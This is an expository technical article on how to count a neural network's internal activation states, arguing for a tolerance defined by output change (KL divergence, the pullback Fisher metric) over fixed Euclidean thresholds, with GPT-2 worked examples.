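# Defining activation tolerance by effect on a network's outputs

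## Why counting activation states requires a tolerance

An activation tolerance is a rule for deciding when two internal states of a neural network count as the same state. Any measure of how much information a network holds at some stage of its computation, whether in states or bits, depends on such a rule, because the states are lists of real numbers, which can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The simplest rule treats two states as the same if they are closer together than some small fixed distance. Another rule treats them as the same if the rest of the network produces nearly the same output from both.

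### Activations and outputs

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. GPT-2 Small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and still used for worked examples because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. After every layer, the model holds an activation vector h at each token position. This vector has d numbers, with d = 768 in GPT-2 Small. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is a running sum of the earlier layers' contributions. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

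If we fix one layer, one position, and the rest of the context, the remaining computation depends only on h, the activation at that layer and position. We call this function the downstream map f. The final layer produces a vector h_L, which the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U, with one row per token, to get a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give the next-token distribution. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, writes this as p_h = softmax(W_U h_L(h) + b_U), where b_U is a constant offset that some models have.

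With three tokens and logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, since the common factor e⁵ cancels in the division. So even at the last step, vectors that are far apart can produce the same output.

### Counting with a fixed distance

A single coordinate that ranges from −1 to 1 has infinitely many possible values, and so does a vector of 768 such coordinates. On a computer the number is finite, because a single-precision number takes at most 2³² values, so 768 of them have at most 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ joint states, or 24,576 bits. But this limit comes from the number format, so it is the same for a trained network and a random one, and it drops to 12,288 bits when the same model runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

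A more informative count has to merge neighbours. The Euclidean threshold ε does this in the most direct way: h and h′ count as the same when the straight-line distance between them is at most ε. The relation does not sort activations into clean classes, because a can lie within ε of b, and b within ε of c, while a and c are further apart. The covering number gets round the difficulty. It is the smallest number N(ε) of balls of radius ε that together contain every activation in the set of interest. Its base-2 logarithm is the size in bits, the length of the label one would need to name a ball that contains a given activation. (A close relative, the packing number, is the largest number of activations one can pick with no two within ε of each other. It is never below N(ε) and never above N(ε/2), so the two grow together.)

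For a box with sides of length L in d dimensions, N(ε) grows roughly in proportion to (1/ε)^d as ε shrinks. The box can be cut into (L/s)^d cubes of side s. The corners of a cube lie s√d/2 from its centre, so if s = 2ε/√d, each cube fits inside a ball of radius ε, and (L√d/(2ε))^d balls are enough to cover the box. The balls' total volume must be at least that of the box, which gives a lower bound on N(ε) that is also proportional to (1/ε)^d. Halving ε therefore multiplies the count by about 2^d and adds about d bits.

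In a unit square, cells of side 0.1 give 100 states, or 6.6 bits, and cells of side 0.05 give 400 states, or 8.6 bits. In a unit box of 768 dimensions, the same two choices give 2,551 bits and 3,319 bits. Real activations do not fill a box. If they lie on a smooth surface of k dimensions, the count grows as (1/ε)^k as the tolerance ε shrinks, and a finite sample of n activations never needs more than n balls of radius ε to cover it. Neither fact determines which ε is right, but a researcher who reports a size in bits has to choose one. For example, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) calculate in *Interpretability as Compression* that sending a GPT-2 activation directly takes 5,376 bits, which is 768 numbers at an assumed 7 bits each.

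### Same behaviour, different count

Using the same ε for every network, say 0.1, would not solve the problem that ε is arbitrary, because the same value can mean different things in two networks that behave identically.

If we double the activation vector at one layer of GPT-2 Small and halve it again before the next layer, every output probability stays the same. But the set of activations at the doubled point is now twice as wide in each of 768 directions. At the same ε, the number of activation states therefore rises by a factor of about 2⁷⁶⁸, which adds 768 bits without changing what the network does. Under the accounting used by Ayonrinde and colleagues, each number needs 8 bits instead of 7 if the grid step stays fixed, so the total rises from 5,376 to 6,144 bits.

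The extra halving step is unnecessary in GPT-2, because each layer rescales the vector to a standard size before using it, which is called layer normalisation. If the embeddings and everything each layer adds to the residual stream are doubled, the normalisation cancels the factor of two, except for the effect of a tiny constant in the formula that prevents division by zero.

Engineers use the same freedom deliberately in quantization, which saves memory and time by rounding a network's numbers to a coarse grid. A few coordinates with very large values make this rounding less accurate. *SmoothQuant* (2022) therefore divides each activation coordinate by its own factor and scales up the matching weights to compensate. The layer's output stays identical, as *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out, but the activations become easier to round and the weights harder. The survey *Mixed-Precision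 Quantization for Language Models* (2025) treats such "equivalent transformations" as a category of technique. Applying one could considerably change the number of occupied grid cells, even though the model is the same at full precision.

The argument extends beyond scaling to any invertible d × d matrix A. If we replace h by Ah and start the next step by applying A⁻¹, the outputs do not change. Volumes grow by the factor |det A|, so for small ε the count shifts by log₂|det A| bits, and a suitable A can make the count arbitrarily large or small. Picozzi calls this an "exact GL(d) gauge freedom". GL(d) is the group of invertible linear maps, and a gauge freedom, in physics, is a choice of description with no observable effect. Picozzi also tested this on trained models by applying random uneven stretches that did not change their behaviour. Agreement between models steadily degraded when measured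 by distances between activations, but stayed constant to machine precision when measured by distances between output distributions.

Stretching and shearing change the count, but rotations do not, because they preserve every distance. Layer normalisation depends on the length of the vector, so a transformer cannot in general absorb an arbitrary A into its existing weights, and A⁻¹ has to be added as a separate operation. One could then fairly object to the whole argument that the altered network is a different network, and that training picks out particular coordinates in which distance is meaningful.

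*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) notes that in theory no single coordinate of the residual stream should have special significance, yet in trained models some do. It tentatively attributes this to a per-coordinate normaliser in Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Across ten independently trained models, Picozzi found a mean rank agreement of 0.62 on which pairs of contexts have nearby mid-layer activations, compared with 0.88 for output distributions. Since 0.62 is well above zero, Euclidean distance in a trained network probably carries some information. But if Elhage and colleagues are right about Adam, some of that information reflects the optimizer, and a count meant to describe what the network does should not depend on that.

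We could make the threshold relative, so that h and h′ count as the same when they differ by less than, say, 10% of the length of h. This handles doubling, because the distance and the threshold double together, but it doesn't handle uneven scaling. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and h′ = (3.4, 4). They are 0.4 apart and the threshold is 0.5, so they merge. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10 and undo this downstream, the vectors become (30, 4) and (34, 4). They are now 4 apart and the threshold is only 3.03, so they no longer merge. The relative rule also fails when activations are shifted, which a fixed ε handles. If we add 100 to the first coordinate of every activation and subtract it again later, the lengths change but the distances don't, so pairs that used to count as different now merge.

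A better measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance along each direction by how much the activations vary in that direction over a dataset. Invertible linear changes of coordinates do not affect it, so the reparameterisation argument alone does not rule it out. However, it does not account for how later layers use the activations. If activations vary widely along a direction that later layers ignore, counting with this distance still gives many states along it. A direction that hardly varies but determines the next token gets no more weight than the ignored one.

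### A dispute about bins

A controversy over the theory of deep learning depended largely on a threshold of this kind. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks, with layers narrowing from 12 units to 2, to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. They tracked the mutual information between the input and each hidden layer, which is the number of bits the layer's activation gives about which input produced it, and is at most 12 for 4,096 equally likely inputs. To get a finite number from real-valued activations, they divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. The information first rose and then fell slowly for most of training. They interpreted the fall as compression of the input, and believed this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

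Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. The original units used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. When they used ReLU units, which have no upper limit, and 100 bins, they found no compression. They then returned to the tanh network and changed only the bin edges, making the bins narrower where tanh flattens out, and the compression disappeared from most layers. With bins as fine as machine precision allows, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits.

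*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that in a network without noise and with strictly increasing units such as tanh, different inputs almost always produce different activations, even if the difference is tiny. The true mutual information between inputs and activations is therefore constant throughout training for a finite set of inputs, and infinite for continuous ones. The curve estimated by binning the activations changes shape with bin size and approaches that constant as the bins shrink. The bins had picked up clustering, in which activations from the same class draw together during training until they share a bin.

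Despite this, the original finding still has some support. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that bins which do not adapt to the data consistently underestimate compression. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks that round their own activations to a coarse grid. This makes the number of states finite, so the information can be computed exactly without bins chosen by the analyst. They saw compression in the output layer every time, in the last hidden layer with tanh, and in no hidden layer with ReLU, so their results partly support each side.

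Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose mutual information because invertible changes of coordinates don't affect it. Saxe and colleagues used a linear network with two weights to show that it loses this property once bins or added noise enter the calculation. Dividing the first weight by c and multiplying the second by c leaves the network's function unchanged, but the information measured in its hidden unit then depends on c. They also objected that the networks under study didn't use the bins or the noise in their own computation. The networks of Lorenzen and colleagues do use rounding. Their later layers receive only the rounded values, so two activations that round to the same point are the same for everything that follows.

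### Letting the output decide

Ordinary networks do not round so coarsely, but we can still use the downstream map f to merge activations. We count h and h′ as the same when the outputs f(h) and f(h′) differ by no more than an output tolerance τ, as measured by, say, the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In the doubled GPT-2, 2h and 2h′ produce the same outputs that h and h′ did before, so the same pairs merge and doubling does not add 768 bits. The same is true of any invertible change of coordinates, linear or not, provided the later computation undoes it. Ayonrinde and colleagues already allow the tolerance on a compressed activation to be either an error in the vector or a change in the model's downstream loss. The count still depends on the choice of τ, but a value such as 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) describes the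 same change in the model's predictions however the network scales its activations.

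## Measuring a change in output and setting the tolerance

Two activations h and h′ are output-equivalent when D(f(h), f(h′)) ≤ τ, where the output discrepancy D measures how far apart two outputs are.

### KL divergence

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two next-token distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

summed over every token i in the vocabulary. A model that predicts q pays a loss of −ln qᵢ when token i comes next, so KL(p‖q) is the average extra loss from predicting q when the tokens really come from p. It is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

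In the earlier example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 had probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a change in the activation lowers the first logit to 1.6, the probabilities become 0.571, 0.313 and 0.115. The three terms of the sum are then 0.1014, −0.0606 and −0.0223, which add up to 0.0185 nats. With τ = 0.02, the two activations just barely count as the same.

With p and q swapped, the sum is 0.0191. The two orders usually give similar values when the change is small, but near the threshold the choice can determine whether a pair merges, so a definition based on KL has to specify the order. A natural convention is to put the original activation's output first and its replacement's output second.

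### Alternatives to KL

A metric is a distance that meets three conditions (Neykov and Akpinar, 2019, *Advanced Statistical Theory II*). It is zero only between identical points, it is the same in both directions, and the distance from a to c is at most the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c (the triangle inequality). KL fails the last two conditions. The table lists the values of KL and six alternatives for the worked pair.

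| Discrepancy | Value for the worked pair | Metric on next-token distributions? |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0185 nats (0.0191 reversed) | No |
| Total variation distance | 0.094 | Yes |
| Hellinger distance | 0.069 | Yes |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 0.194 | Yes |
| Change in loss | +0.152 or −0.248 nats, depending on the token that came next | No, it can be zero between different distributions |
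| Top-token agreement | The top tokens agree | No, for the same reason |
| Distance at a later layer | 0.4 if measured between logits | No, it can be positive between identical distributions |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences |pᵢ − qᵢ|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event, meaning any set of tokens, such as all the verbs. This makes it the easiest measure to interpret, but it doesn't depend on how likely the event was to begin with. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 and a rise from 0 to 0.01 both score 0.01, while KL is 0.0002 nats for the first and 0.01 for the second.

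The Hellinger and Fisher–Rao distances both compare the square roots of the probabilities in two output distributions, p and q. Since each distribution sums to 1, the vectors √p and √q lie on the unit sphere. The Hellinger distance H is the straight-line distance between them divided by √2, and the Fisher–Rao distance is twice the length of the arc that joins them along the sphere. The two distances rank pairs of outputs identically. For small changes, KL is roughly 4H², or half the square of the Fisher–Rao distance, so a KL of 0.02 nats corresponds to about 0.07 on the Hellinger scale and 0.2 on the Fisher–Rao scale.

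KL and squared Hellinger distance stop matching when some token becomes far less likely under q than under p. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (Compton, Lugosi and colleagues, 2026) proves that KL is at most about 4.75H² if no token's probability falls by more than a factor of e, and that the bound grows with the logarithm of the largest factor by which any token's probability falls. If a token drops from a probability of 0.001 to 10⁻⁹, KL is about 0.013 nats, and if it drops to 10⁻³⁰, KL is about 0.06. The Hellinger distance is almost the same in both cases. It is debatable whether it should differ more, since nobody sampling from the model would notice the difference.

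None of the measures so far depends on what the tokens mean. They give the same value whether probability moves from "big" to "large" or the same amount moves from "big" to a token that reverses the meaning of the sentence.

Change in loss, the behavioural option in Ayonrinde and colleagues' compression work, requires text whose next token is known. It compares −ln p and −ln q for that token alone, so it ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Rises and falls can also cancel over a corpus, so the average change can be zero even if every output has changed a lot. KL averages the same signed difference over tokens drawn from p, and that average is never negative. However, change in loss is the only measure in the table that shows whether the predictions got better or worse.

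Top-token agreement ignores how confident the network is. With two tokens, the outputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) agree even though their KL divergence is 1.57 nats, while (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) disagree at a KL of only 0.0008 nats. It is still the right test of the next step for a model that always emits its most probable token, and it distinguishes at most as many states as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

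Measuring distance at a later layer saves compute, because the computation can stop there. But it has the same problem as the Euclidean threshold, since somebody could double the later layer's activations and halve the weights applied to them, which would change the distances without changing the network's outputs. Even at the logits, distance can differ from the change in output. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) are 8.7 apart and give the same probabilities.

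### What a tolerance of 0.02 nats means

Pinsker's inequality uses KL to limit how much probabilities can differ. *Compressive Statistical Learning with Random Feature Moments* (2017) states it for the total variation norm, the full sum of absolute differences, which is at most √(2·KL). The total variation distance is half of that, so it is at most √(KL/2). If two activations are equivalent at τ = 0.02, no event's probability differs by more than √0.01 = 0.1 between their outputs.

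For events of middling probability, the limit is close to the largest change the tolerance actually permits. Moving a two-way output from 0.50 to 0.60 gives a KL of 0.0204 nats, slightly over the tolerance, and the three-token pair above moved by 0.094 when the limit for its KL value was 0.096. For rare events the limit is much too high, because a token with almost no probability can rise only to about 0.02 before the KL reaches 0.02 nats. Even so, the relative change can be enormous. A token that goes from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.001 nats, so this tolerance is unreliable for detecting changes in rare outputs.

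Another way to interpret τ is by the number of sampled tokens an observer would need to tell the two outputs apart. Balasubramanian, in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability Distributions*, uses Stein's lemma to answer a question of this kind. Suppose an observer sees N independent samples, all from p or all from q, and has to say which. If one kind of error stays below a fixed rate, the smallest achievable rate of the other kind shrinks roughly as e^(−N·KL) when N is large. For a KL of 0.02, setting e^(−0.02N) to 5% gives N = ln 20/0.02, or about 150 samples.

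That figure is optimistic, because the lemma applies to large N and allows the other error rate to be anything below 100%. A normal approximation suggests that an observer with 150 samples and a 5% miss rate would raise a false alarm about 21% of the time. Keeping both error rates at 5% takes around 270 samples.

When both types of error matter, the Hellinger distance is the more natural guide. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) restates the classical result that the number of samples needed to bring the error below 1/10 is within a constant factor of 1/H². At 0.02 nats, H² is about 0.005, so 1/H² is about 200, which agrees in order of magnitude. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends this result to unequal error rates, where the formula uses other members of the Hellinger family or the related Jensen–Shannon family.

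These samples are repeated draws from one context. In ordinary use a model draws only once from each context, so a reader of a single token has almost no chance of detecting a change of 0.02 nats. Setting τ to this value is still a convention. Dividing τ by four halves the largest possible shift in probability, to 0.05, and quadruples the number of samples needed to detect the change.

Balasubramanian's problem was similar to counting activations. He wanted a neutral prior over the parameters of a statistical model, but a uniform prior over parameter values depends on how the model is parameterized. He proposed giving equal weight to all *distinguishable distributions* instead, and treated two distributions as indistinguishable when the KL between them is below a constant divided by N, the number of samples. The output tolerance applies the same test to activations instead of parameters,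 with τ corresponding to a number of samples.

### Why a tolerance gives no classes

Suppose two activations count as the same only when they produce exactly equal outputs. Then if h matches h′ and h′ matches h″, h must match h″, so the activations fall into separate equivalence classes that are simple to count in principle. But outputs vary continuously, so there are usually infinitely many classes.

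A positive tolerance removes the infinity, but equivalence is no longer transitive, so it doesn't divide the activations into classes. The Euclidean threshold had the same problem. Suppose three activations produce outputs that are choices between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.59 and 0.68 for the first token. The KL divergence is 0.016 nats from the first output to the second and 0.018 from the second to the third, so both neighbouring pairs are equivalent at τ = 0.02. From the first to the third it is 0.069, more than three times the tolerance. The same thing happens with total variation, even though it is a metric. The distance is 0.09 for each neighbouring pair and 0.18 between the first and third outputs, so a threshold of 0.1 gives the same pattern.

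One way to get classes is to merge any two activations connected by a chain of equivalent neighbours. But if the activations are dense enough, these chains run from an output of 0.01 to one of 0.99, and every activation ends up in the same class. Another way is to divide the outputs into fixed cells, but then 0.499 and 0.501 may land in different cells, and the result depends on where the edges lie, as it did in the dispute over bins.

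Covering and packing numbers can be defined without equivalence classes by using tolerance regions in place of balls. The tolerance region of an activation is the set of activations equivalent to it. In the example, the region around 0.59 includes all three activations, so the covering number N(τ) is 1. The packing number M(τ) is 2 because 0.50 and 0.68 are not equivalent.

The inequality that links the two numbers in the Euclidean case holds for any distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For a threshold δ, Neykov and Akpinar write it as

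M(2δ) ≤ N(δ) ≤ M(δ).

The right-hand part holds because a largest packing is also a cover. If some point were further than δ from every chosen point, it could be added to the packing. The left-hand part holds because two points more than 2δ apart cannot share a region of radius δ, so each needs its own. Both steps still hold when different activations have identical outputs, and so are at distance zero, because neither step uses the metric condition that distinct points be a positive distance apart.

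Covering and packing numbers are easy to work out for binary outputs under the Fisher–Rao distance, which places all probabilities from 0 to 1 along an arc of length π. At a threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to 0.02 nats, each region covers a length of at most 0.4. Eight regions therefore cover the arc, and sixteen points fit on it with every gap above 0.2. This infinite set of outputs thus holds 3 bits by covering and 4 bits by packing. The difference grows with dimension, up to roughly one bit for each direction in which the outputs can vary, so anyone reporting a figure in bits should state whether it comes from covering or packing.

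The left-hand inequality can fail for KL, because its proof needs the triangle inequality, which KL does not satisfy. Compton and colleagues avoid this problem for the full set of distributions over V tokens. They first cover the set with balls in Hellinger distance, which does satisfy the triangle inequality. Within each ball, they then choose enough representatives that every distribution has one giving each token at least 1/32 of its probability under that distribution. This caps the ratio in their bound and turns the Hellinger cover into a KL cover. Combined with an earlier lower bound by Tang, their result shows that the number of regions grows as (1/τ)^((V−1)/2) for τ up to 1.

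The exponent is half what a Euclidean threshold would give because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Dividing τ by four therefore has the same effect on the count as halving a Euclidean threshold. However, the constant multiplying 1/τ in the theorem's upper bound is about 2 × 10¹³, so the theorem establishes how the count grows but is of little use for estimating the count itself.

### Causal states and agent memory

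The theory of predictive states uses the same construction, but merges histories instead of activations. Two histories of a random process belong to the same causal state when they give exactly the same probabilities for the entire future. Because the probabilities must be equal, causal states are true equivalence classes. Some processes have finitely many causal states, but Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) point out in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* that most need infinitely many.

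Marzen and Crutchfield therefore accept a small loss of predictive power. Their processes come from a generator with a finite number of hidden states, so an observer can summarize the past as a list of probabilities, one for each state. They divide the space of such lists into cubes of side ε and treat each occupied cube as one state. The loss, which they measure as the information about the future that is missing from the cube's label, shrinks at least in proportion to ε. The number of states needed for a loss of at most d then grows no faster than (1/d)^D, where D is the box-counting dimension of the occupied set, which need not be a whole number.

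In their three example processes, D is about 0.3, 1.8 and 1.9, so halving the permitted loss multiplies the bound by about 1.2 in the first and 3.7 in the last. They compare this with the familiar method of using the last L symbols as the state, where the exponent can be arbitrarily large even for a process with finitely many causal states. That method counts two different long strings as separate states even when they support the same prediction.

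Fixed-size cubes also set a straight-line threshold, but on coordinates that directly determine the predictions. A small cube therefore guarantees a small loss, while a small ball of activations does not.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, which have to compress long interaction histories into a limited memory. An agent with K memory states picks an action based on the current query and one state. The loss from merging histories is the reward the agent gives up by not having the full history. Several histories can share a state at tolerance ε when one action is within ε of the best for all of them. The decision covering number is the smallest number of such groups needed to include every history, and the decision packing number is the size of the largest set of histories in which no two can share a state.

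Here, every pair of histories in a set can be compatible without one action suiting the whole set. Imagine three histories and three actions, where each action is right for two of the histories and useless for the third. Every pair of histories shares a right action, so the packing number is 1. No action suits all three, so the covering number is 2, which would be impossible under the inequality for metrics. The paper proves a weaker relation that still holds in this setting, which is that K states cannot keep the worst loss within ε if the packing number at 2ε exceeds K. It also proves that deciding whether K states suffice is NP-complete even when all the rewards are known, so for large problems one should expect to find bounds rather than exact minima.

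The paper has some evidence that similarity of description is a poor guide to what can be merged. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the rank correlation between descriptive similarity and compatibility of evidence was 0.103. Retrieval by description recovered 66% of the relevant evidence, while the paper's method, which separates histories when they call for different answers, recovered 83%. The comparison used text rather than activations, and it comes from the method's inventors, but this kind of mismatch would make a Euclidean count misleading.

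### Three choices behind any count

Before counting equivalent activations, we need to specify whether the discrepancy compares only the next token or the whole continuation. By the chain rule for KL, the divergence between two distributions over continuations is the divergence at the first token plus the expected divergence at each later one. It can't be smaller than the next-token value, so at the same τ a count based on continuations is never lower. The gap can be wide, because an activation may hold information that the model uses only later. Small differences also add up. At 0.02 nats per token, the divergence over 150 tokens is 3 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound on total variation distance. Marzen and Crutchfield use the whole future, but they suggest a one-step loss for processes in which the total predictable information is infinite.

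The definition also has to specify the contexts, because two activations that are equivalent in one text may not be in another. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* counts the memory states needed for each query separately, since its agent sees the query before it selects a memory state. If each of ten yes-or-no queries divides the histories in two, two states are enough for any one query, but a memory written before the query arrives may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to cover all ten.

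The tolerance τ can limit either the worst-case or the average change in output. Compton and colleagues use worst-case covers, in which every distribution must lie within the tolerance of some representative. Marzen and Crutchfield average their loss over pasts. Any cover that meets a worst-case limit also meets the same limit on the average, so limiting the average never requires more states and can require far fewer. But an average limit of 0.02 nats would allow one activation in 100 to have its output change by 2 nats if the other 99 kept theirs exactly, and a change of 2 nats is enough to cut a token's probability from 0.90 to about 0.08.

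## The pullback Fisher metric and how well it predicts output change

So far the output tolerance applies only to pairs of activations, but counting states requires the size and shape of the whole tolerance region around an activation. Testing every nearby vector in 768 dimensions is infeasible. For small changes, the pullback Fisher metric G, a single d × d matrix computed at h, gives the approximate KL divergence for a step in any direction.

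### From logits back to activations

Let z be the vector of logits and p = softmax(z) the next-token distribution. If the logits change by Δz, the definition of KL simplifies to

KL = ln(Σ pᵢ exp(Δzᵢ)) − Σ pᵢ Δzᵢ.

When we expand this in powers of Δz, the first-order terms cancel. The second-order term is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. In matrix form,

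KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ F Δz, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax output. Adding the same number to every logit correctly gives zero, because a constant has no variance.

In the earlier three-token example, the second-order formula gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.665 × 0.335 × 0.4² = 0.0178 nats when the first logit is lowered by 0.4. The exact value was 0.0185 or 0.0191 nats, depending on which distribution comes first in the KL divergence, but the formula gives the same result for both orders.

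The unembedding matrix turns a change in the final vector into a change in logits, Δz = W_U Δh_L. Substituting this gives KL ≈ ½ Δh_Lᵀ H Δh_L, with H = W_Uᵀ F W_U. H is the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U when we draw token a's row with probability pₐ. A step in h_L therefore changes the output distribution to the extent that it raises the logits of some plausible tokens relative to others, and has almost no effect if it raises them all equally.

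The last ingredient is the Jacobian J of the layers between h and h_L. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of h_L changes with coordinate j of h. For a small step δ, the final vector changes by about Jδ, so

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ, with G = Jᵀ H J.

The layers are nonlinear, so Jδ omits a part of the change that is quadratic in δ. KL has no first-order term, so this part affects it only at cubic order or smaller. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula this way for an intermediate layer of a transformer, and Picozzi uses the same formula. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) derives a version that covers the activations at all token positions in the context together.

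In 1945, C. R. Rao proposed a distance between probability distributions based on Fisher information, now called the Fisher–Rao distance. For small steps, √(δᵀGδ) approximates the Fisher–Rao distance between the two outputs. Chentsov later proved that the Fisher metric is, up to scale, the only metric on distributions that stays the same under every transformation that preserves statistical information. Pulling back a metric means carrying it from the output of a map to its input. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg did this in 2018 for the latent spaces of generative models, and Arvanitidis and others extended it to the Fisher–Rao metric in 2022. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel pulled the Fisher metric of a classifier back to its input space to study adversarial examples.

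### The tolerance region as an ellipsoid

Setting ½ δᵀGδ ≤ τ makes the tolerance region an ellipsoid centred on h, with axes along the eigenvectors of G. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the output by about ½λs², so the half-width of the region in that direction is √(2τ/λ).

Suppose there are two directions, with eigenvalues 4 and 0.04. At τ = 0.02 the half-widths are √(0.04/4) = 0.1 and √(0.04/0.04) = 1. No Euclidean threshold fits this region. With ε = 0.1, two activations that are 0.2 apart along the long axis count as different, although their outputs differ by only 0.0008 nats. With ε = 0.5, two activations that are 0.5 apart along the short axis count as the same, although their outputs differ by about 0.5 nats, 25 times the tolerance. If an eigenvalue is zero, the half-width is infinite and the eigenvector is a null direction.

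The region also grows as the model becomes more confident. With two tokens of probability p and 1 − p, the predicted KL is ½p(1 − p)s², where s is the change in the difference between their logits. At p = 0.5, that difference can change by 0.4 before the predicted KL reaches 0.02 nats, and the exact KL there is 0.0199 nats. At p = 0.99, the formula allows a change of 2, but the exact KL is 0.011 nats for a change of 2 towards certainty and 0.042 nats for the same change in the other direction. The true region is therefore lopsided, and the ellipsoid only roughly approximates it. Whether 0.02 nats is small enough for the approximation depends on the context.

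### What a change of coordinates does to G

A fixed ε failed because someone could replace h by Ah, for any invertible matrix A, and undo the change at the start of the next step. The new Jacobian is then JA⁻¹, by the chain rule, so the new metric is

G̃ = (JA⁻¹)ᵀ H (JA⁻¹) = A⁻ᵀ G A⁻¹,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. The step δ becomes Aδ, and

(Aδ)ᵀ G̃ (Aδ) = δᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ G A⁻¹ A δ = δᵀ G δ.

The predicted output change is the same as before for every step, so the same pairs of activations merge. In the doubled GPT-2, G is divided by four and each half-width doubles, which matches the doubled distances between activations. The proof is the same for a smooth nonlinear change of coordinates, with A as the Jacobian of the change at h.

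The eigenvalues of G do change, however. If we divide the second coordinate in the example by 10, its eigenvalue rises from 0.04 to 4, and the tolerance region becomes a circle of radius 0.1. Whether G is far from spherical therefore depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce, although its rank does not.

### Rank and the Gauss–Newton matrix

The rank of G is the number of independent directions that have any second-order effect on the output. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. F has rank V − 1 for a vocabulary of V tokens, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so the rank of G is at most the smaller of d and V − 1. In a two-class classifier, G has rank 1 at every layer, however wide the layer is. In GPT-2 Small, d is 768 and V − 1 is 50,256, so the vocabulary doesn't limit the rank. The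 final layer normalisation limits it slightly, since everything passes through that step on the way to the output. It removes any change in the mean of the vector's coordinates and almost any change in the vector's length, which leaves 766 of the 768 directions. In practice most of the remaining eigenvalues are tiny.

G is also known in optimisation as the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second derivative of the loss −ln p_y on a token y, taken with respect to h, is G plus a term that combines the curvature of the intervening layers with the prediction error. The Gauss–Newton approximation drops this term, and Wang and colleagues show that the remainder is G for any token y.

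Mudarisov and colleagues bound the dropped term by a constant times √(2ε*), where ε* is the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model's output. An output tolerance compares the new output with the model's own original output, so the target is p itself, and both the dropped term and the first-order term are zero. With real text, the target is a single token, and the first-order term at h is usually not zero. G then describes only part of the curvature and none of the first-order term, so it cannot by itself predict a change in loss.

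### Computing G

The most direct way to estimate G uses no derivatives. For a step of length s along a unit vector u, uᵀGu ≈ 2·KL/s², so running the later layers with and without a step along one coordinate gives one diagonal entry of G. Steps along two coordinates at once give the off-diagonal entries. For d = 768, this takes 295,296 KL values, each affected by rounding error because KL shrinks with the square of the step length.

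Automatic differentiation is more efficient. A Jacobian–vector product gives Jv, the effect on the final vector of a small step along v, and a vector–Jacobian product gives Jᵀw by backpropagation. We compute Gv by applying J, then H, then Jᵀ, without writing out G or J. We don't need to store F either, since Fu = p ⊙ u − p(p·u), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Predicting the KL for a particular step δ requires only the Jacobian–vector product, because the predicted KL is half the variance of the logit changes W_U Jδ.

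Wang and colleagues computed the full Jacobian for GPT-2 Small but considered this out of reach for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 8 billion parameters each and d = 4,096. The difficulty is building G, which takes 4,096 Jacobian products that their method would have to repeat at each of 30 steps for hundreds of prompts. Storing G would take only 67 megabytes in single precision.

So they approximate the leading part of G. They multiply G by 70 random vectors, take the subspace the results span, and multiply G by a basis of that subspace. This takes 140 products and yields the 50 largest eigenvalues with their eigenvectors. They also limit F to the 1,000 most likely tokens, estimate Jv by running the later layers at h + 10⁻⁴v and h − 10⁻⁴v, and keep J fixed for all 30 steps. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as much computation and, surprisingly, was less accurate.

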